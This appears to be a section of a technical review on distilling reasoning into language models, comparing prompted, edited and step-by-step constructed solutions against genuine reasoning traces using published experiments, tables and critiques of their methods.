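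The student trained on wrong answers and the one trained on correct answers each solved 86 of the 256 test problems by majority vote. The student trained on wrong answers did slightly better on single attempts, but the difference is too small to mean much on a test of this size. Du and colleagues conclude that the student learns from the reasoning process, and that a trace with a wrong answer often contains sound intermediate steps. They did not check the steps, so the wrong traces may have been nearly right or badly flawed.

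Length had a modest effect. Majority voting solved 69 problems after training on the shortest traces and 95 after training on the longest, but most of that gain came between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, and pass@1 peaked at 6,000. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*, found a steadier rise. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 300 examples at a time, and its accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 87.6% with 1,500-token examples to nearly 93% with 12,000-token examples. In both experiments the number of examples stayed fixed, so the sets with longer traces also contained more text. The gain could come from the extra training data as much as from length.

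*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) found little benefit from either kind of filter in a much larger experiment. Guha and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers, used different filters to cut them to 31,600, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each result. For mathematical training data, the student trained on a random half averaged 64.8% on three mathematics benchmarks. Keeping only answers that a GPT model judged correct gave 61.4%, and keeping the shortest answers gave 63.7%. Training on everything gave 65.6%, and Guha and colleagues stopped filtering answers. The small loss from choosing the shortest answers suggests that length matters less with tens of thousands of traces than with 50, though even R1's short answers are usually long for a non-reasoning model.

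### Filtering prompted solutions differently

If wrong answers teach as well as right ones, the answer check wastes data. Without it, Du and colleagues could have kept every prompted solution of sufficient length, including those for problems that their teacher never solved. Two other results also suggest that wrong solutions can teach well. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that students trained only on flawed solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of students trained on correct ones. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, to solve a number puzzle while showing particular behaviours such as backtracking. Training a student on wrong solutions prepared it for reinforcement learning just as well as training it on a mixture that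 included right ones.

The case for keeping wrong solutions is weaker for Du and colleagues' own prompted solutions. A wrong trace from QwQ presumably still contains the checking and backtracking that make its right traces useful, but a wrong solution from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct may contain only a short derivation with a mistake in it, which would teach the student nothing. Du and colleagues did not fine-tune a student on the prompted solutions that failed the answer check, so whether those solutions would help is unknown.

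The length results don't transfer easily either. Even the shortest set of QwQ traces averaged 2,421 tokens, twice the length of the prompted solutions, so the table doesn't cover traces of about 1,200 tokens. Raising the minimum to 3,000 tokens would have left at most 202 solutions under the instruction-only prompt and 530 under the example prompt. That might be enough, since 20 QwQ traces were. But longer QwQ traces probably contain more checks and alternatives, whereas a prompted solution can be longer just because it is wordier. As a control, Gandhi and colleagues replaced the reasoning with placeholder text of matching length, which brought no improvement.

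A filter could instead look for the behaviour itself and, in the invented example above, keep the 25 solutions that really backtrack. Neither Du and colleagues nor Pang and colleagues tried this. It would need a judge that follows the mathematics well enough to tell a real correction from a staged one, and GPT-4o did poorly when Wang and colleagues asked it to pick out correct answers with flawed reasoning.

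## Fine-tuning a base model on the filtered solutions

Du and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on each of their two filtered sets of prompted solutions and tested the resulting models on Comp-Math-24-25. As a positive control, they also fine-tuned the same model on 20 and on 50 reasoning traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. If these traces had also failed, the problem might have been in the training rather than in the prompted solutions.

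Each run updated the weights 50 times at a learning rate of 0.00001, which sets how far each update moves them. Each update used 1,024 solutions, or the whole set if it had fewer. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct was again the baseline.

| Training data | Solutions | Average tokens | Total tokens | pass@1 | maj@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, instructions only | 2,499 | 1,162 | 2.90 million | 12.26% | 14.84% |
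| Prompted, with examples | 4,953 | 1,214 | 6.01 million | 11.49% | 14.45% |
| QwQ traces | 20 | 3,400–3,800 | 68,000–76,000 | 17.10% | 27.73% |
| QwQ traces | 50 | 3,444 | 172,000 | 19.29% | 33.59% |
| None (Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct) | – | – | – | 11.72% | 16.14% |

Under majority voting, the students trained on prompted solutions solved 38 and 37 problems, slightly fewer than the roughly 41 solved by the 72-billion-weight model. A student trained on 20 real traces solved 71, and one trained on 50 solved 86. By Du and colleagues' definition, only the real traces put the base model into reasoning mode.

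The two prompted sets that failed held 17 and 35 times as much text as the 50 traces, and roughly 40 and 80 times as much as the 20 traces. The difference during training was smaller because every student received 50 updates, which covered the 50 traces 50 times but the prompted sets only about 20 and 10 times. Students trained on the prompted sets still processed about seven times as much text as those trained on the 50 traces.

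Du and colleagues do not report how Qwen2.5-32B scores with no fine-tuning and an ordinary prompt, so it is hard to tell how much the prompted solutions taught it. The solutions probably taught it something, since the base model did worse with the 20 traces in its prompt. The model fine-tuned on solutions from the example prompt scored close to its prompted teacher (9.62% and 13.28%), as context distillation predicts.

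### How firm the result is

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The student trained on 20 traces solved 33 more problems than the better student trained on prompted solutions, a difference of more than three standard errors even if we treat the two scores as coming from separate sets of problems. Luck in a single training run is also an unlikely explanation. Du and colleagues trained students on 12 different sets of 50 QwQ traces, and none scored below 18.70% pass@1 or 26.95% maj@64. They trained five students on prompted solutions, including three on edited versions described in the next section, and none scored above 12.36% or 15.75%. *LIMO* (2025) also supports the positive control, reporting that a model fine-tuned on hundreds of long examples beat models trained on 100 times as much data by 40.5 percentage points.

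The choice of training settings is a more serious worry. Du and colleagues tried five combinations on the 50 QwQ traces and kept the one that scored best on Comp-Math-24-25, which is also the test set.

| Learning rate | Updates | pass@1 | maj@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 50 | 6.52% | 12.50% |
| 0.00001 | 50 | 19.29% | 33.59% |
| 0.000001 | 50 | 8.53% | 18.36% |
| 0.00001 | 100 | 18.60% | 31.64% |
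| 0.00001 | 200 | 15.05% | 32.42% |

Choosing settings on the test set slightly inflates the traces' score, but they would also have come out ahead with 100 or 200 updates. A bigger problem is that nobody tuned the settings for the prompted solutions. With the wrong learning rate, genuine reasoning traces gave a lower pass@1 than the prompted solutions did. The best and worst settings differ by 12.8 points of pass@1, more than the 7 points between the 50 traces and the instruction-only set. So poor settings could in principle make good data look bad.

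The training settings probably do not explain the result. Better settings would mostly make the student a closer copy of its teacher, and the student trained on the example prompt's solutions already does slightly better than the teacher. Still, a few more runs of 50 updates would have settled the question with little compute.

### Smaller and larger students

The positive control worked only for the 32B student. When Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on the same small sets of QwQ traces, the 7B model stayed below the 72B baseline and the 14B model only slightly exceeded it. Testing prompted solutions on these two students would have been pointless, because a failure could not be blamed on the data.

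Small students can learn from reasoning traces, but they seem to need many more of them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solves 15.0% of the AIME 2024 problems without further training, according to Guha and colleagues. After fine-tuning on a set of about 1,000 traces it solved 16.7%, and the 14B version solved 30.0%, as *Long-Short Chain-of-Thought Mixture Supervised Fine-Tuning Eliciting Efficient Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports. Guha and colleagues trace the progress of a series of 7B students:

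| Training traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| about 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% |
| 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% |

The problems and the teacher also changed, so quantity is not the only cause. But a 7B student can evidently learn to reason well, and Du and colleagues' experiment failed at least as much because the training sets were tiny as because the model was small.

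If a 32B student responds to 20 traces and a 7B student needs tens of thousands, larger students may also respond to weaker examples. A base model with several hundred billion weights might learn from prompted solutions what Qwen2.5-32B could not. No experiment here tests this, so the negative result has been shown only for students of about 32 billion weights.

### One teacher

Relying on a single teacher, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, is the limitation most likely to overturn the conclusion. Some teachers' solutions train a student much better than others', even on identical problems. In *OpenMathInstruct-2*, Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on short solutions from two non-reasoning teachers, with the same number of solutions to each problem. The student scored 37.9% on held-out MATH problems when Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct wrote the solutions, and 30.1% when the student's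 own base model did.

Reasoning models also vary in how well they teach, and stronger models are not always better teachers. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 reasoning models solve the same 5,000 problems and trained five base models on each set of solutions. Qwen3-14B's average score on four mathematics benchmarks ranged from 54.1 to 77.4, depending on the teacher. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, was often a worse teacher than QwQ-32B, which came within about a point of the best teacher for all five students. Du and colleagues used an earlier version of QwQ, so their positive control may have had an unusually good teacher. Similarly, in *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the strongest of several teachers, Kimi-K3, produced the weakest student on the CL-bench benchmark.

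Yang and colleagues offer a way to predict which traces will suit a student. For each token $t_k$ in a trace, they record its *surprisal*, $-\log p_\theta(t_k)$, which is high when the student considers the token improbable, and its *rank* $r_k$, which is 1 for the token the student considers most likely. They then compute

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k r_k}{\sum_k -\log p_\theta(t_k)}.$$

A low ratio means that the tokens are improbable but still rank near the top of the student's predictions, so the text is new to the student but not foreign. In a simulation, the average ratio per token was 1.69 for text in the student's dominant style, 1.30 for text in a familiar but less common style, and 2.23 for text in an alien style. Over real traces, the ratio correlated strongly with the trained students' scores (an average rank correlation of 0.86).

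This suggests one reason prompted solutions might teach so little. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was trained from the same base model as the student, and its solutions are probably close to what the student would write anyway. A teacher from another model family might do better, but Yang and colleagues used only reasoning models as teachers. Nobody has reported the ratio for prompted solutions, though computing it would take a single pass of the student over the text.

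Prompt formatting also matters. Toshniwal and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct worked examples in a compact format, but 57% of its solutions used the format it had learned in training instead. When they removed the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, that share fell to 0.1%. Du and colleagues do not mention trying this. It might have made their teacher model write more like QwQ.

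### Other subjects and related tests

These results all come from competition mathematics problems with numerical answers. The subject may matter, since BOLT, discussed in a later section, reached the opposite conclusion with a different pipeline and mostly non-mathematical queries. No one seems to have published a rerun of Du and colleagues' test with another teacher or subject.

In *self-distillation*, a model receives extra information in its prompt, such as the correct answer, and then learns to behave the same way without it. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two such methods on code, science, tool use and mathematics, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights and OLMo-3-7B. The gains did not consistently carry over to unseen problems, and they came largely from overfitting or from passing on reasoning behaviour that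 the model already had. This agrees with the negative result. A prompt can bring out what a teacher already does, but adding information to it does not reliably produce better reasoning to pass on. The agreement is only suggestive, because the model is its own teacher in these methods, unlike in Du and colleagues' method.

### Whether more data would help

Prompted solutions are easy to generate, so a researcher could follow up on the negative result by generating a thousand times as many. Yeo and colleagues ran the closest experiment to this, with Llama-3.1-8B as the student. Two teacher models attempted each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH between 32 and 256 times, and the researchers kept the correct solutions. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long traces, and Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct wrote short solutions. The researchers trained students on sets of increasing size and tested them on MATH-500,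 a sample of 500 test problems.

With the short solutions, accuracy levelled off below 55%, and going from about 0.25 billion to 1.5 billion tokens added only about 3 points. With QwQ traces, accuracy passed 70% and was still rising at 3.5 billion tokens.

The teacher wrote these ordinary short solutions without being prompted to explore. Du and colleagues' prompted solutions are longer but seem to contain little more reasoning, so they would probably follow the lower curve. Their larger set has 6 million tokens, about one-fortieth of the amount beyond which the gains were so small, so adding more may still help before the curve flattens.

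The height of the plateau also depends on how varied the problems are. Yeo and colleagues enlarged their sets by adding solutions to the same 7,500 problems. Toshniwal and colleagues trained the same base model on 14 million short solutions by Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, covering about 600,000 problems. The model reached 67.8% on the full MATH test, with no sign of levelling off. In a smaller experiment, they kept the number of solutions at 256,000 and raised the number of distinct problems from 1,000 to 6,500, which added 10.5 points. Their solutions averaged about 237 tokens in a sample, so the 14 million come to roughly 3.3 billion tokens, close to the largest amount of QwQ text in Yeo and colleagues' comparison. On MATH, this student learned almost as much from short solutions to very varied problems as from long traces for a few thousand problems.

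Du and colleagues instead trained on prompted solutions to only 50 problems, with an average of 50 or 99 solutions per problem. Using more problems didn't help with reasoning traces. A student trained on five traces for each of 10 problems scored 21.19% pass@1, compared with 19.29% for one trace for each of 50. If the traces mainly teach a way of working, a few problems are enough to show it. Short solutions seem to teach mathematics itself, which takes many problems. Training on prompted solutions to thousands of different problems would therefore be a fairer test, and the student might well score above 12%.

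Asking for chatty, detailed solutions may hurt the student model. Toshniwal and colleagues compared two solution formats for the same set of problems, and the student scored 44.5% when trained on solutions averaging 237 tokens and 40.6% when trained on wordier ones averaging 331.

A higher score from a huge set of short solutions would not show that the student had learned to reason at length. Toshniwal and colleagues' 8B student matched Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on MATH, with 67.8% against 67.9%, which partly meets a definition of reasoning based on beating a much larger model. On the harder AIME 2024, it solved 3 of 30 problems, against 6 for the 70B model and 2 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Long traces did no better. Yeo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 200,000 QwQ traces, and it solved 3.5% of AIME 2024, or about one problem. Llama-3.1-8B is too weak at this level to show which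 kind of data is better for hard problems.

The Qwen models are stronger and give a clearer comparison. According to Toshniwal and colleagues, Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on more than a trillion tokens of synthetic mathematical reasoning before it had released any reasoning model. That model scores 83.6% on MATH but solves 5 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, or 17%. Guha and colleagues trained the general Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had less mathematical training, on 1.2 million QwQ traces, and it averaged 69% on the same contest. Even if those traces averaged 10,000 tokens each, they would total 12 billion tokens, or 1.2% of a trillion.

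## Adding checks and corrections by editing or step-by-step assembly

A model that does not check its work while solving a problem might still be able to add checks to a finished solution, or write each check in response to a separate prompt. These methods are attractive because the model has to do only one thing at a time and the researcher can require a check.

### Three editing prompts

Du and colleagues started with the 4,953 solutions from their example prompt that had passed the filter. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model that wrote the solutions, edit each one under three editing prompts.

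The first prompt instructs the model to add self-questioning, verification and self-correction throughout the solution, with at least three to five moments of checking. Suggested wording includes "Hold on, did I consider all the possible cases?" The model must keep the original content and structure and may not add sections or headings. The second prompt is the same but includes the 20 QwQ traces as templates.

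Du and colleagues' third, more ambitious prompt gives the model a correct solution and a randomly chosen incorrect one. It asks the model to work three to six subtle mistakes from the incorrect solution into the correct one, then discover and correct each of them naturally, without phrases like "for demonstration purposes" that would reveal the mistakes are staged. Du and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each edited set.

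| Training data | Average tokens | pass@1 | maj@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited solutions | 1,214 | 11.49% | 14.45% |
| Edited, instructions only | 1,384 | 12.08% | 15.62% |
| Edited, with 20 QwQ traces | 1,345 | 12.36% | 15.75% |
| Merged with a wrong solution | 1,406 | 11.10% | 15.23% |
| None (Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct) | – | 11.72% | 16.14% |

The three students solved 39 or 40 of the 256 test problems by majority vote, against 37 for the student trained on unedited solutions and about 41 for the 72-billion-weight baseline. The test is too small to distinguish these scores. The student trained on 20 unedited QwQ traces solved 71.

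Du and colleagues conclude that the inserted patterns were superficial, and the length of the added text supports this. The first prompt added 170 tokens to the average solution for three to five checks, or 34 to 57 tokens per check, which is a sentence or two. Merging added 192 tokens for three to six mistakes, which leaves 32 to 64 tokens for each mistake, its discovery and its correction. These figures are rough, because the editor may also have cut text, as it did when the researchers tried the first two prompts on human-written solutions.

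Every edited set still holds 4,953 solutions, so it seems nobody filtered the solutions again after editing. This matters most for the merged set, where the model could have carried a planted mistake through to the final answer. The edited data also still depends on reasoning models, because all the original solutions came from a prompt that contained 20 QwQ traces, and the second editing prompt reuses those traces.

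### Why a staged correction teaches so little

The first two prompts leave the model very little to correct, because the solutions had already passed an answer check and the model has to keep their content. Nearly every check it inserts can therefore only confirm what is already there. The edited text will probably resemble the earlier invented response to the counting problem, which was a short solution with remarks added.

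A student trained on thousands of such solutions sees that a check is a pause after which the solution continues as before. The merged solutions do contain corrections that change the result. For the counting problem, one might read (this example is invented too):

> There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6. The overlap is 8, so 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. Wait, something feels off here. Numbers on both lists should not count at all, so I take the 8 away twice and get 25.

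The correction is sound, but nothing in the text gives a reason to doubt the 33. In the reasoning trace from the first section, a test on a smaller range exposed the error. Here the editor adds the doubt because its prompt contains the correct solution, which the student will not have at test time.

This can be put more exactly. Let $s$ be the correct solution that the editor sees, $y_{<t}$ the text so far, and $e(y_{<t}, s)$ the probability that the editor expresses doubt at this point. The student sees only the problem $x$ and the text so far, so the probability of doubt that minimises its training loss is the average

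$$p^*(\text{doubt} \mid x, y_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[e(y_{<t}, s) \mid x, y_{<t}\big].$$

A student will learn to express doubt equally often after right and wrong steps unless it can already tell them apart, in which case it could learn to express doubt only after the wrong ones. The editing therefore teaches a way of correcting mistakes but not the ability to notice them. QwQ wrote its traces without seeing a correct solution, so whatever prompted its doubts was usually in the problem or the preceding text, where a student can learn to use it.

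Training on merged solutions can also teach a student to make the planted mistakes, since supervised fine-tuning makes every token in the training text more likely. If a student learned to make four such mistakes per solution and caught each one 90% of the time, it would catch all four in only $0.9^4$, or about 66%, of its solutions. The student trained on merged solutions scored only 0.4 points of pass@1 below the one trained on unedited solutions, so it probably learned to make such mistakes only weakly, if at all.

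### Training on the hinted model's probabilities

Mitra and Ulukus (2025), in *Semantic Soft Bootstrapping*, also show a model a right and a wrong solution, but they use the result differently. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct is both teacher and student. It attempts each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, four times. If some attempts are right and others wrong, the researchers pick one right attempt at random and one wrong attempt, preferably with the most common wrong answer. They put both in the prompt and ask the model for a detailed solution that warns of possible errors but does not reveal that the model has seen other attempts. They keep the new solution if its final answer is correct. They obtained 256 examples from 950 problems.

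Du and colleagues trained their student to reproduce the edited text. Mitra and Ulukus train theirs to match the probabilities that the hinted model gave to every possible next token. If $h_i$ stands for the two attempts shown with problem $x_i$, and the new solution $y_i$ has $m_i$ tokens, the loss over $n$ examples is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\tau^2}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{\tau}_T(\cdot \mid h_i, x_i, y_{i,<j})\,\big\|\,p^{\tau}_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i, y_{i,<j})\big),$$

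where $\tau$ is a temperature above 1 that flattens both distributions, so that less likely tokens also count. This is context distillation with a different prompt for each problem. Teacher and student start with the same weights, so at the outset the loss is zero wherever the hint makes no difference to the next token. Training therefore concentrates on the places where knowing the right and wrong attempts changes what the model would write. With ordinary fine-tuning, the student also receives a push toward every token that the teacher happened to sample.

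The researchers compared this with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem.

| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.6% | 0.0% |
| GRPO, 2,000 problems | 44.8% | 3.33% |
| Hinted self-distillation, 256 examples | 55.4% | 13.33% |

The 10.6-point lead over GRPO on MATH-500 is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of problems. The 10-point lead on AIME 2024 comes from solving four problems instead of one. The main weakness is the low starting score. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives 65.9% for the untrained model on the full MATH test, which is higher than even the trained model scored here. Mitra and Ulukus count only answers that the model puts in a box, and they also require a box in every training example, so some of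 the gain may come from the model learning to box its answers.

The student's outputs hardly changed in length during training, so longer reasoning did not cause the gain. The researchers take this as evidence that better reasoning does not require more tokens. The method does not try to produce a long chain of thought as Yeo and colleagues define it, and it uses nothing from a reasoning model, but it does need a known answer to every problem. No run used ordinary fine-tuning on the same 256 solutions, so it is unclear how much the token probabilities contributed. Adhinarta and colleagues also found that gains from similar methods often fail to carry over to unseen problems, which is another reason for caution.

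### Assembling a solution from separate actions

In the editing experiments, the model had to invent doubts about a solution it knew to be right. If a model instead builds the solution in stages, it can check partial work before anyone knows how the problem ends. Yeo and colleagues built such a system after studying the chains of thought that OpenAI published for o1-preview, which they sorted into five kinds of action:

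- *Clarify*: restate the problem and say what it requires, without solving it.
- *Decompose*: propose the next subgoal, and two alternatives that begin with "Alternatively,".
- *Solution step*: carry out the calculation for the current subgoal and nothing else.
- *Reflection*: verify the result by a quick calculation of a different kind, such as substituting values or working backwards, and decide whether the subgoal has been met. If not, propose another.
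- *Answer*: give the final answer and stop.

Each action has its own prompt. A simple program keeps a log of the text so far, and the model's output at each stage determines which action comes next. On the counting problem, the model might first write the goal of counting the multiples of 4 and 6, then compute 33, then test the method on the numbers up to 12. The test fails, so the model would propose another approach, such as "Alternatively, count in blocks of twelve", and return to solving. This loop can run several times, and the whole log becomes the training text, with nothing deleted.

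The researchers used a non-reasoning model such as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for most of the actions but found reflection too difficult for it, so they used o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model from OpenAI, for that action. The list of actions in the constructed solutions thus came from one reasoning model and all the self-correction from another. Of all the constructed data in this section, these solutions depend most on reasoning models.

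For comparison, they collected traces from QwQ-32B-Preview on the same 7,500 MATH training problems. They filtered both kinds of data for correct answers, kept about 200,000 examples of each, and fine-tuned a separate Llama-3.1-8B student on each set. They then gave both students the same reinforcement learning and tested them on two familiar mathematics tests and two broader ones. The broader tests were TheoremQA, which has 800 questions that call for theorems from mathematics, engineering, physics and finance, and 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions in 14 subjects.

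| Training | Data | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Constructed | 48.2% | 2.9% | 21.0% | 18.1% |
| Fine-tuning | QwQ traces | 54.1% | 3.5% | 21.8% | 32.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then RL | Constructed | 52.4% | 2.7% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then RL | QwQ traces | 59.4% | 4.0% | 25.2% | 34.6% |

The student trained on QwQ traces did better on every test at both stages, although the AIME scores are too low to be informative. Yeo and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can significantly improve this student but not the one trained on constructed solutions. The table supports this only for questions outside the subject of the training data. On MATH-500, reinforcement learning added 4.2 points for the student trained on constructed solutions and 5.3 for the one trained on QwQ traces. On TheoremQA, it raised only the QwQ-trained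 student's score, by 3.4 points.

The gap is largest on MMLU-Pro, at almost 14 points after fine-tuning. All the training problems were mathematical, and the action prompts told the model to act as a mathematics professor who sets subgoals and computes. A student model that has learned to treat every question this way may do badly on history or law. The researchers do not give the student's MMLU-Pro score before fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell whether the QwQ traces raised the score or the constructed solutions lowered it.

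This result counts against the explanation that constructed solutions fail because their checks are fake. A reasoning model wrote these checks in response to a real partial solution, and it was told not to repeat the original calculation. The checks may have been sound but surrounded by text that a student model could not learn from. The author changes at every reflection, from a model that seldom corrects itself to one that does so readily, and the student has to imitate both. The format may also be too regular. Every solution goes through the same five actions, whereas a reasoning model can check twice in one line or abandon an approach halfway through a calculation. Yeo and colleagues did not try having o1-mini write every action, which would have distinguished between these two explanations.

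### Merging attempts with a critique of each

Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *T1*, construct solutions from complete attempts, as in the merging prompt above, but examine the mistakes more closely. They first have several language models attempt a problem and check the attempts against the known answer. Then they prompt a model to examine each attempt separately, identifying the error and its underlying cause if the attempt is wrong and verifying the conclusion if it is right. Another prompt combines the attempts and critiques into one chain of thought that leads from the false starts to the answer. Some of these chains merely listed different approaches and then presented the correct one, so the researchers added a last step in which a model rewrites the whole text.

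They describe their models as trained without directly distilled long reasoning. The critiques make the corrections less arbitrary than in Du and colleagues' merged solutions, since a model has at least worked out why each mistake is a mistake. The results after supervised fine-tuning alone are mixed:

| Model family | MATH-500, ordinary chat version | MATH-500, constructed data | AIME, ordinary chat version | AIME, constructed data |
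|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 50.1% | 60.2% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.9% | 77.2% | 13.7% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.8% | 83.4% | 13.6% | 24.9% |

The 14B student's scores fell on both tests, but the 32B student gained 11 points on AIME. This gain is the best evidence in this section that constructed solutions can teach a base model something about hard problems. The 32B student still scored only half as high on AIME as QwQ-32B-Preview (50.0%). Further reinforcement learning raised its score to 50.6%, so most of its improvement came after training on the constructed data.

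Another group got much worse results with data from the same source. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, selected about 5,000 hard problems with constructed solutions from the data set that Hou and colleagues had released. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-7B on these and, separately, on about 50,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces from the OpenThoughts collection. The table gives accuracy, with average response length in tokens in parentheses. Omni-MATH contains olympiad-level problems, and LiveAOPS contains problems from a forum.

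| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Omni-MATH | LiveAOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 47.04% (630) | 3.33% (2,202) | 19.00% (1,430) | 17.34% (1,601) |
| 5,000 constructed solutions | 19.72% (1,151) | 6.67% (2,254) | 5.80% (1,917) | 10.21% (2,764) |
| 50,000 R1 traces | 82.88% (5,078) | 33.33% (15,507) | 38.40% (9,380) | 49.52% (9,057) |

The constructed solutions made the model's responses longer and cut its accuracy on MATH-500 by more than half. The model improved only on AIME, where it solved two problems instead of one. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results to the simple strategies used to generate such data, which they think cannot capture a strong model's reasoning.

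The comparison is unfair to the constructed data because the other set is ten times larger and probably contains even more than ten times as much text, since its solutions are far longer. A 7B student seems to need tens of thousands of traces, so 5,000 R1 traces might not have achieved much on AIME either. The comparison lacks a student trained on 5,000 R1 traces.

The size of the set does not explain why accuracy fell by 27 points, though, since too little data should leave a model roughly where it started. Something in the data or the training did harm. The problems were chosen for difficulty, so a small base model was learning from solutions full of failed attempts at problems it could not do. It may have learned to make such attempts without learning to recover from them, as in the calculation with four planted mistakes. Poor training settings could also be responsible, since the wrong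 learning rate can spoil training even on genuine reasoning traces. Hou and colleagues report much milder results for their larger models, which suggests that the data alone do not ruin a model.

Chen and colleagues trained both students further with reinforcement learning under the same conditions. The student that began with constructed solutions improved steadily and its responses grew longer, but it needed more training steps than the other to reach comparable results.

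### An outline from o1, expanded by GPT-4o

Chae and colleagues had more success by borrowing a plan instead of the reasoning itself. Their *Long CoT Collection* contains about 100,000 solutions written by GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model from OpenAI. When they prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, it rarely wrote more than 1,000 tokens, and it lost coherence if they made it continue for longer. They therefore split the work into writing an outline and expanding it.

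The outlines come from o1. OpenAI hides o1's reasoning trace, but the ChatGPT website summarizes it in short headings. The researchers copied these headings by hand for 1,000 questions. They also calculated how many hidden tokens o1 used by subtracting the number of tokens in the visible response from the total that OpenAI's API reports.

To write a solution to a new question, they first look up outlines for similar ones. Two questions match well if they share a subject and need a similar amount of reasoning. The score multiplies a subject match (one point for the same main category and 0.2 for each shared subcategory) by a measure of how close the two lengths $a$ and $b$ are:

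$$1 - \left|\frac{\min(a,b)}{\max(a,b)} - 1\right| = \frac{\min(a,b)}{\max(a,b)}.$$

For example, lengths of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens give 0.5. With the best matches in its prompt, GPT-4o estimates how many steps the new question needs and writes an outline. When the matches were left out, its outlines went straight from question to answer, with no verification or alternatives. GPT-4o then expands the outline one heading at a time. For each heading, it is given the text so far, the current heading and the next one. After the last heading, it writes the final answer. GPT-4o also filters the solutions by comparing each answer with a reference answer, and 76% passed.

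The constructed solutions look quite different from R1's. The word "wait" appears in all of R1's sampled solutions but in only 4% of the constructed ones. Words beginning with "verif" appear in 60% of R1's solutions, 27% of the constructed ones and 4% of those GPT-4o wrote on its own. The reasoning model o3-mini compared R1's solutions with the constructed ones on 100 questions that R1 had answered correctly. It preferred the flow of the constructed solutions but rated their strategy and correctness slightly lower. A model judging flow may well favour tidy text written to an outline, but tidiness is probably not what makes reasoning traces useful.

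Chae and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models on the collection and tested them on general questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

| Model | GPQA Diamond, before | GPQA Diamond, after | MMLU-Pro, before | MMLU-Pro, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.7% | 36.4% | 43.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.6% | 39.9% | 49.9% | 51.4% |

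Llama's gain is the main result, but its starting score is what guessing would give, since each GPQA question has four options. Before training, it either knew nothing useful about these questions or failed to express what it knew. Afterwards, it answered 27 more of them correctly. The Qwen model gained about five questions, which could be due to chance. Its 39.9% is close to the 38.9% of Bespoke-7B, a model of the same size trained on R1 traces, and well below the 49.1% of DeepSeek's own 7B model distilled from R1. The researchers say that training on the collection brought no dramatic improvement over direct distillation.

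A further test of whether length matters limited the outlines to half or a quarter of the usual number of steps. Student models trained on the full, half and quarter versions scored 66.6%, 60.7% and 57.6% on MATH-500. At a quarter of the steps, GPT-4o had to fit so much into each step that the reasoning became confusing, so this test doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

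Their main claim is that this training makes later reinforcement learning more effective. With up to 32 attempts per problem, the trained Llama model solved more problems than the untrained one at every number of attempts. The Qwen model overtook its untrained version only at around 16 or 32 attempts. The share of problems solved within 32 attempts (Pass@32) matters for reinforcement learning because a model can be rewarded only for right answers that it sometimes finds. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning with GRPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the largest model that fitted on their hardware. The untrained base model gained 5.4 points on MATH-500 and 5.6 on GPQA. The same model gained 13.3 and 11.5 points when it was first fine-tuned on the collection, or 2.5 and 2.1 times as much.

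These differences are large, but the model has only half a billion weights, about a sixtieth of the size of Du and colleagues' student. A base model that small can learn a lot from any 100,000 worked solutions, including how to lay out an answer. Chae and colleagues did not compare the collection with the same number of ordinary short solutions by GPT-4o, or with R1 traces, so the experiment shows that fine-tuning on these data is better than no fine-tuning, but not whether the long outlines made the difference.

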